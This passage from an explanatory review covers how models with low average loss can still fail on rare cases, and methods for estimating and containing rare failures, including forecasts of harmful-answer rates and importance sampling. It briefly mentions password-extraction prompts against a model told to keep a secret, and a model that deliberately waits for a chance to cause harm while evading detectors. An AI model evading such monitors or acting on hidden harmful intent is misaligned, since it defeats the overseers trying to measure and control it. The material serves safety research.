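Later work finds a similar pattern in language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the average KL divergence between models that differ only in their seed. Models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. Late in training, larger models moved back towards agreement faster, while the smaller ones never moved back. When two models disagree about an infrequent token, at least one of them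 must be wrong about it.

By contrast, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found highly consistent training across seeds and model sizes, apart from some outlier runs. It covered 45 new training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. The result suggests that the seed usually has little effect on the overall course of training, but predictions could still differ between seeds on rare tokens. Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence of accuracy, since any number of single-rate accident models would all predict 0.0015.

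### Minimizing the largest loss

If averaging the loss hides errors on rare cases, developers could instead minimize the largest loss on any training example, as Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) propose in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. They consider a classifier trained on a mixture of typical and rare examples. If rare examples make up less than a fraction *ε* of the data, a classifier with an average error of *ε* may be wrong about most of them. When the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, a classifier whose largest loss is below 1 has labelled every training example correctly, including the rare ones.

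Learning to get rare cases right may take surprisingly few rare examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler imagine a face detector that has learned from typical pictures that eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour matter, but not which of them a face must have. A watermelon with eye-like marks could fool it. Suppose the correct rule requires all four features, and each of the 15 rules that leave out one or more fails on at least an eighth of rare pictures. The chance that any of these wrong rules fits 50 random rare pictures is below 2 percent. If training requires the detector to fit all 50 examples, it will almost certainly learn the correct rule.

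Their algorithm is a game between two players. One player chooses the training examples, drawing half at random from the whole set and, for the rest, increasingly favouring those the model gets wrong. The other player is an ordinary training method that learns from the chosen examples. Ordinary training slows down because most examples stop being useful. At an error rate of 0.13 percent, the model gets only about one example in 769 wrong and has nothing to correct on the others.

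Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested this on about 274,000 image crops, of which 28,000 showed faces. Their method reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had 0.13 percent training error after 14,000 passes. On new images, the error rates were 0.14 percent for their method and 0.35 percent for ordinary training, so the gain was not just memorization. Those rates are averages, so they do not show how the gain divides between typical and rare images. The researchers had also ensured that a perfect solution existed by first training a network and keeping only the images it labelled correctly.

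In a misspecified problem, minimizing the largest loss can move the error from one condition to another. If the insurer chooses the single accident rate that minimizes the error in the worse of the two conditions, that rate is about 0.20. The error on ice falls from 2.56 nats to 0.22, but the error in ordinary conditions rises to 0.22 because the forecast there is 200 times too high. The average excess loss becomes more than 80 times as large. A model has to distinguish icy trips from ordinary ones to predict both well.

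Mislabelled data is another difficulty, because one wrong label can determine the largest loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest training on a random subsample that probably contains no wrong labels, or letting the algorithm ignore a fixed number of examples. In their example, subsampling succeeds with at least 97 percent probability if rare examples outnumber wrong labels by about 4,600 to 1. A fact that appears only twice in web text is unlikely to meet that condition. The largest log losses in text would also often come from details nobody could predict, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number, from which a model has nothing to learn.

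### From possible errors to actual ones

The *ε*/*p* bound and the accident example prove that a model with a low average loss can still fit rare cases badly, but not that any particular language model does. The bound describes the worst case, in which all of a model's errors fall in one place. A model that learns a general method, such as multiplication, improves on common and rare inputs together. A neural network can also usually change its forecast when "black ice" appears in its input, so we wouldn't expect it to fail in exactly the same way as the single-rate model.

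Still, there is some reason to expect errors to be concentrated in rare cases. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's expected effect on the model's parameters during training is proportional to how often it appears. Adjustments from a rare fact are few and erratic, and later adjustments from common material often overwrite them. If a model has not retained who a particular person born in 18th-century France was, it can keep its loss low by predicting that the person was a peasant. Like the insurer's 0.0015, this is a good guess for the group but can be a bad one for the individual. This argument gives a reason to look for errors on rare cases, but it doesn't show how many there are.

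An overall score on everyday tasks can hide where a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Much of that drop could be chance, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four independent answers all right only 89 percent of the time. The type of error is more revealing, as 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. These tasks are not rare, though, so the result is a warning about averages in general and does not establish that models predict rare cases poorly.

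The kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe would give better evidence. A stratified test splits the held-out data into groups, for example by how often a fact appears in the training text, and scores each group separately. Facts suit this test because the lowest possible loss on a clear question with one fixed answer is close to zero, so a high loss is nearly all error. A shifted test changes the source of the data, as with the new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

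D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 copies of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. They had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Every copy's ratings had a correlation with human ratings of between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the copies' gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

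To count as tail misfit, an error must also recur on new cases of the same kind. The likely cause is misspecification if the error persists as data accumulate while the model class stays fixed, and underspecification if the error changes with the random seed. Finding models with equal average loss but unequal success on rare tasks would be especially direct evidence that low average loss can hide errors on rare cases. How much an error matters depends on the decisions people base on the prediction.

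A few cases are enough to detect a large error. If five of ten icy trips end in accidents, the insurer can reject a rate of 0.0015, because at that rate the chance of five or more would be about two in a trillion. An insurer that knows to record ice needs only about 10,000 random trips to collect ten icy ones. An insurer that has never thought of ice could have records of the same 10,000 trips and see only 15 accidents in total, as the model predicts.

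## The view that errors on rare cases can be found and contained

The third view is that a predictor does not have to be right everywhere if its developers can estimate before release how often it will fail on rare cases, and catch those failures in use. For example, an insurer could safely use a model that is wrong about black ice if the insurer knew how often the model failed and had a person take over whenever the roads froze.

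### Testing until nothing fails

The simplest estimate comes from running the model on *n* independent cases and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

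Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 trials if one fails. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would fail ten times a day if people used it a million times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use, and it bounds only the overall error rate. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input that makes up a millionth of the data. A test of 300,000 random cases has a 74 percent chance of containing no such input. Testers who know about this kind of input can test it directly. If they run 3,000 trials on it and see no failures, the rule bounds its failure rate at one in a thousand, and so its contribution to the overall rate at one in a billion. Reaching the second bound with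 random cases would take three billion trials without a failure.

When a model's failure rate is far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of random tests, the results reveal almost nothing about the size of the rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the number of observed failures is then almost always zero, whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Estimating such rates requires more information from each test than whether the model passed or failed.

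### Forecasting from the worst scores in a small test

A language model usually chooses its words at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer a query safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a particular bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that passes a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. The highest of these probabilities in a small test can be used to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries:

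1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share *S* of the queries scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, *S* is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to these ten points. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
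5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. The forecast score is *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which ln *S* falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

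For example, suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the eight in between lie on the line connecting them. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by two thirds. The forecast for the worst query is about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries and about 1.7 percent among 100,000, although no query in the test had a probability above 0.01 percent.

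Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

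A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ten, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. The gap was wider in forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, where the tail method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve by 3.3 to 4.0. A curve fitted to all the queries mostly reflects the ordinary ones, much as average loss does.

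Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be computed in a single run of the model. Harmful answers can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as its test, whereas a popular assistant may answer billions. The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is doubtful when some users are trying to make the model misbehave.

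### When the forecast is too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the forecast's systematic bias into its sources. Even if the tail follows the assumed straight line, the method overestimates the worst score on average for almost any test size and deployment size a developer would choose. This is partly because the method fits a line that predicts shares from scores, then uses it in reverse to predict scores from shares, which overstates how fast the scores rise when the points are scattered. A tail that thins out faster than the line increases the overestimate, while one that thins out more slowly partly offsets it.

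Overestimating is the safer error, and forecasts need some margin anyway. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the worst of *n* queries exceeds the true *Q*(*n*) about 63 percent of the time, so even a perfect estimate of *Q*(*n*) would usually be too low for the worst case. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time, which suggests that they were usually above *Q*(*n*).

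The forecast can be far too low, however, if the test set misses a rare kind of failure that appears in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a program that moves through a small grid to a goal. About 1.5 layouts in a thousand were full of traps. On average, the test set contained 0.15 of these layouts and the deployment set about three, so there was about an 82 percent chance that they would be absent from the test set but present in deployment. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from trap-free layouts, and the line fitted to them reflects only how the program fails without traps.

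They found the same problem in a language model that had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Most test prompts were moderately difficult, but a few in the deployment set were much better at extracting the password. In one illustration, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35 percent chance that the model would reveal the password, but the true chance was about 93 percent.

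They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of cases into a small test set and a larger deployment set, used the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error, without letting it do so by failing more often. On passwords absent from this training, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold. Ordinary training against leaks made the model about equally safe but improved the forecast less than 20-fold. The main experiment used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its training pool included the rare, effective kind of prompt, which developers could not include if they had never come across it.

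### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each test query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a test can miss if it samples only one reply per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without special tricks and had an automatic judge mark which replies were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

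| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors may account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly marks one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would produce at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

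To avoid drawing thousands of replies per request, they use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, in a way that makes harmful replies more likely. They then draw *k* replies from this steered model and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

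$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if reply *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful reply 20 percent of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those replies. The original's estimated failure rate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the steered model, this estimate is based on about 100 harmful ones, while 500 replies from the original would most likely contain none.

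Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. Their method also worked for estimating how often two models invented facts or flattered the user, although the researchers tested each behavior on only 20 leading questions. Estimates of rates well below one in 10,000 are harder to check, because 10,000 ordinary replies would usually contain no failures. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

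Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make failure more likely. Some paraphrases raised the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low when another user words the same request differently, and developers need estimates for many wordings.

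Importance sampling can also search over inputs by drawing them from an altered distribution. It fails if that distribution excludes a region where the model goes wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum observe that building a suitable distribution generally requires the information the method is supposed to provide.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, hopes to estimate failure rates without finding any failures. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to track a distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculate what fraction of it leads to harmful outputs. A second network would classify outputs as harmful or harmless.

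The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how this could save work. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ trials, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total. This shortcut depends on independence, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

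Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, compared early versions of this idea with importance sampling on three small language models. They chose outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Their main method based on the model's internals splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare output. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs.

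That ranking partly reflects how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their score is undefined for estimates of zero, which were common, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the true failure rate could not make that adjustment. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that can handle zeros. They found that searching over inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

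Parulekar and Liu also tried reaching the rare output in stages. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight steps with a probability of one in ten each. Their method estimates each step using artificial activations that have passed the earlier steps. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because its errors tended to be overestimates.

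The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls its own layer-by-layer approach "fundamentally flawed," in part because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, compute it again in the next and check that the two match. They always match, but a method that handles the layers separately may treat the answers as unrelated coin flips and estimate a 50 percent chance of a match. Accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are also computationally infeasible in general. The center hopes only for estimates good enough to detect a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately, and nobody yet knows how to build a detector that such a model couldn't evade.

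Researchers have made progress on a simpler problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic kind of neural network from its parameters, without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the details. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about as much computation as *N* random samples require, it could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 percent.

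However, these networks were untrained and had random parameters. Training creates structure that the algorithm does not track, and the Alignment Research Center's next step is to extend the algorithm to trained networks. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the eventual plan is to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. The center's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

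### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Even a good estimate of the failure rate doesn't prevent the next failure. To contain failures in use, a system has to detect when it may fail and do something safer, such as stopping, looking up a fact or handing over to a person. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme on such systems.

The theory starts from the problem that an agent learning by trial and error can make a permanent mistake. Suppose it must choose once between two actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to none. If it knows nothing about them, it can learn which is which only by trying one, and then it cannot switch. With a mentor to show it the right action, it does not have to guess. Plaut and colleagues designed an algorithm that mostly follows a standard learning method but asks the mentor when the current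 situation differs too much from those it has seen.

They proved that both the number of requests and the agent's regret grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with acting as the mentor would. If requests grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 1,000 times in a million steps and 10,000 times in a hundred million, so the share of steps with a request would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. The guarantee also covers permanent mistakes. An agent that makes one at the start loses reward on every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. For average regret to grow more slowly than that, the chance of such a mistake must shrink towards zero.

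The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity exactly. Plaut calls exact measurement unrealistic. If the similarity measure treats a road one degree above freezing as nearly the same as a road one degree below, the agent may not ask for help just when the accident rate jumps. The proof also assumes that a mentor is available whenever the agent asks, and limits the kinds of behaviour the agent may have to learn. A related design, the pessimistic imitator, asks its mentor when the explanations it still considers plausible conflict.

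Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that has no mentor but can either act or take a safe option with a reward of zero. It explores cautiously, starting with situations close to its training and moving outwards. Its regret, now measured against the best possible policy, also grows more slowly than the number of steps. This result holds only if the reward for acting doesn't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary who looks for the agent's weak spots would violate the second condition.

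Recognizing unfamiliar situations has proved difficult in practice. Plaut describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent succeeded about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still avoiding every obstacle. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level and compared several rules for deciding when to do so.

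Two simple rules worked best. Under the first, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was low, which is useful only if it tends to make mistakes when that probability is low. Under the second, it asked at random on each step, so it was more likely to get help if it took a long time. More sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask for help. Plaut calls the results moderate at best and notes that asking at random on each step works only because heading for the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might get help too late.

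Language models can sometimes act cautiously if told to. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models a list of circumstances in which they had to stop, in 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. They did not test whether a general reminder to be safe would have worked as well.

### Rare cases that nobody has thought of

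All these methods need some sign of the rare case before it happens, and the insurer whose records leave out ice has none. A forecast from the worst scores would need icy trips to score differently from others before the accident, but the model gives every trip the same 0.0015. Importance sampling would require sampling icy trips more often, but the insurer can't pick them out. An agent that measures unfamiliarity from the recorded details would treat an icy trip as an ordinary one and not ask for help.

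Analysing the model's internals would not reveal the problem either. It could confirm that the output is always 0.0015, but the true accident rate on ice is a fact about roads that the model does not contain. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar limit for a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity to cause harm. If the testers do not know about that opportunity and cannot construct it, they cannot determine what the model will do when the opportunity arrives.

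Testers can recognize many harmful replies from a language model without knowing in advance which query will produce them. Factual errors are harder to catch. A wrong founding year for a village school looks just like a right one, so a tester has to check the year against another source before any of these methods can count the answer as a failure.

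## Whether larger models learn rare skills

Finding and containing errors on rare cases would matter less if larger models made fewer of them. The scaling-law formula predicts that average loss will fall as models and data grow, but not which inputs will improve. To find out whether larger models learn rare skills, researchers have developed theories of why average loss falls smoothly and tested them by training models of many sizes.

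### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill is a piece of knowledge or a procedure that lowers the loss on the inputs that use it, such as knowing the capital of Chad or how to continue a numbered list. The theory assumes that a model has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first. It also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that a random input uses the *k*th most common skill with probability

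$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here *α* is a positive number, and *ζ*(*α*+1) is the sum of *k*^−(*α*+1) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To get from these frequencies to a loss curve, suppose that each input uses exactly one skill, and that the average loss on such inputs is *b* before the model learns the skill and *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has a loss of

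$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of inputs that use a missing skill, and the approximation replaces it with an integral. The loss above the floor *a* falls as *n*^−*α*.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size, and excess loss falls with size at the same rate. It falls more slowly with the amount of training data. Suppose learning a skill takes *τ* examples that use it. With *D* training examples, a model can learn every skill for which *Dp*ₖ is at least *τ*, so *n* grows as *D*^(1/(*α*+1)) and excess loss falls as *D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)).

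Suppose *α* is 0.4 and a model has learned the 1,000 most common skills. The next skill comes up about once in 49,000 inputs, so few users would notice it was missing. But the missing skills together cover about 5 percent of inputs. To cut that share tenfold, the model would have to learn 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, times as many skills.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Skills learned | 1,000 | 316,000 |
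| Share of inputs that use a missing skill | 5.1% | 0.51% |
| Frequency of the next skill | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 156 million |
| Parameters needed, relative to the smaller model | 1 | 316 |
| Data needed, relative to the smaller model | 1 | 3,200 |

The larger model therefore takes about a million times as much computation.

In this theory, a larger model fails on fewer inputs, but its errors on those inputs are as large as a smaller model's. If a missing skill leaves the model guessing at a yes-or-no question, each affected input adds 0.69 nats. The smaller model guesses on one input in twenty, so its excess loss is only 0.035 nats. At every model size, all of the excess loss comes from the rarest skills, spread over a great many of them.

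Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker showing which subtask applied. Each subtask had its own hidden set of three bits, and the answer was whether those three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with *α* = 0.4. They trained simple networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, and separately varied the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

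The average loss fell smoothly, roughly at the predicted rates. The loss on each subtask stayed high until the network or the training set reached a certain size, then dropped sharply, generally at smaller sizes for more common subtasks. The results were noisier for network size than for training set size, possibly because a network's random starting point influenced which subtasks it learned. The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can arise from many sudden improvements. But the researchers designed the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the experiment is not evidence that natural text satisfies them.

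Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is mixed. They measured the loss of seven open Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens. The losses of the six smaller models fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model's loss did not fit well. Predictions of some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several. Either most predictions draw on several skills, or learning is more gradual than the theory assumes. Michaud and colleagues call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption."

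They also tried to measure how often a small model uses each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose losses depended on the parameters in similar ways. Ranked from largest to smallest, the group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but tests it only weakly.

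If an exponent of 0.083 describes the skills in natural text, rare skills account for a far larger share of uses than in the example. The 1,000 most common skills would cover less than half of all uses, and cutting the uncovered share to a tenth would take about a trillion times as many skills. The theory also implies that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters (an exponent of 0.23 for data if the one for parameters is 0.3), but fits of the scaling-law formula have found the two exponents about equal. One possible reason for the mismatch is that larger networks learn more from the same data, an effect the theory leaves out.

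### Token losses that drop in steps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for sudden improvements in much larger training runs. They recorded the loss on individual tokens in held-out text and fitted each token's loss over training with an S-shaped curve that falls from a high plateau to a lower one. The midpoint of the drop is the token's learning time.

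The researchers did more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. One long run followed a single model through training, 50 varied the amount of data, and 60 varied the size of the model. In each comparison, the average loss fell smoothly, while the loss on individual tokens dropped at very different points. When the researchers lined up these drops by their midpoints, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learned early and late. They could therefore use one shared shape and the number of tokens learned at each stage to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

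Loss dropped early in training for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, approximately following a power law. It tended to drop late for rare tokens, tokens in computer code, and tokens that the model could predict only from a long stretch of preceding text. In the examples that Wang and colleagues compared across random seeds, loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in each run, so the order isn't just due to chance. Loss on some tokens had not improved by the end of training.

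This supports the idea that scale gradually reaches rarer material, but the steps may be less distinct than the fitted curves make them look. Fitting an S-shaped curve produces a midpoint even if the model's predictions of the token improved gradually. Wang and colleagues use the curve as a simple summary and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. Rare tokens also aren't the same as rare skills. The word "not" is very common, but predicting it in a sentence about which mushrooms are safe to eat may take rare knowledge.

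### Why small models miss rare tasks

To find out what holds small models back, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first studied a simple network that had to perform up to 32 tasks with a limited number of internal units. The answer to each task depends on several features of the input, and each feature accounts for part of the answer's variance. Huang and colleagues proved that a network with *N* units has the lowest average loss if it keeps the *N* features with the highest utility:

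$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where *π*ₖ is the frequency of task *k* and *λ*ₖⱼ is the variance that its *j*th feature accounts for. Dropping a feature adds *λ*ₖⱼ to the loss whenever the task comes up, so it adds *π*ₖ*λ*ₖⱼ to the average.

In the main experiments, the variances within each task fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose one task makes up 10 percent of the data and another 0.25 percent. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.0025, while the common task's sixth feature has a utility of about 0.0028. The network therefore keeps six features of the common task before it keeps any of the rare one. A larger network keeps more features, in the same order of utility. The main feature of a rare task can still outrank the lesser features of a common one, so frequency alone does not determine the order.

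Training also has to preserve what the network learns from a rare task until the next example arrives. While a small network still makes errors on common tasks, nearly every training step pulls its units towards them. An example of the rare task moves the network slightly in the right direction, and then the common tasks undo the change. In the simplest case, with one unit and two tasks, the part of the unit devoted to the rare task shrinks over *G* steps without an example by a factor of about

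$$e^{-2\eta G}$$

where *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is 0.01, about 14 percent is left after 100 steps and practically nothing after 1,000. A larger network has room for the common tasks and some to spare. Once it performs them well, they hardly change it any more, so it can build on each rare example.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting the missed examples all at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little each time and forgot it before the next batch, while large ones accumulated what they learned. In a separate experiment, training for ten times as long as usual did not enable networks to learn tasks that had been beyond their capacity.

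### Experiments with language models

The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with examples of invented tasks mixed in. For one task, they gave each of 100 random words a different number from 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these words and a third word that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". The other task was to add the two numbers and drop any hundreds. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the rest, so a model could not do well just by memorizing examples.

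The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and their accuracy on new pairs showed that they had learned the hidden order of the words. Only larger models that saw the addition task relatively often learned its general rule.

The language models also showed signs of forgetting. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the loss on the task was higher, even though the total number of examples was the same. In the model with 20 million parameters, training on ordinary text often pushed the neurons most involved in the comparison task along the same axis as training on the task did, which helped or hindered the task by chance. In the model with a billion parameters, the two kinds of training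 pushed these neurons in almost independent directions.

The most direct evidence about average loss comes from comparing models with the same loss on ordinary web text (language loss). When the comparison task appeared between once in 42,000 and once in 420,000 tokens, models of all sizes had roughly the same task loss at a given language loss. When it appeared only once in 4.2 million tokens, larger models had a lower task loss at the same language loss. The smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different level. Larger models usually reach a given language loss earlier in training, so they probably did better after seeing fewer examples.

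Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ in how well they perform a rare task. The task has practically no effect on the average, because guessing between the two possible labels adds 0.69 nats once in 4.2 million tokens, or less than two ten-millionths of a nat per token. A developer who compared the models by their language loss could not tell which had learned the task.

The invented tasks may be harder to learn than natural rare skills, since nothing else in the text helps with an arbitrary ordering of 100 words. A natural rare skill, such as converting an obsolete unit of measurement, can build on common ones like multiplication. Huang and colleagues also didn't test models with more than 4 billion parameters, or smaller ones trained for much longer than usual. So the skill frequency at which the smaller models fell behind may be quite different for today's leading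 models.

### Lack of capacity or a failure of training

A small model that misses a rare task may have the capacity to perform it. Huang and colleagues designed their simple tasks so that even a small network could learn each one separately, and they note that developers can often teach a small language model such skills in a later stage of training. If some setting of the model's parameters would perform the task, missing it is a failure of training rather than misspecification in the strict sense. The experiment with bunched examples supports this for language models, because it changed only the timing of the examples and kept their number and the model the same.

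The distinction is less clear in the simple network. The best network of a given size for the whole mixture leaves out the features with the lowest utility, so perfect training would leave them out too. This is approximation error for the mixture as a whole, even though the network has room for any one of the missing tasks.

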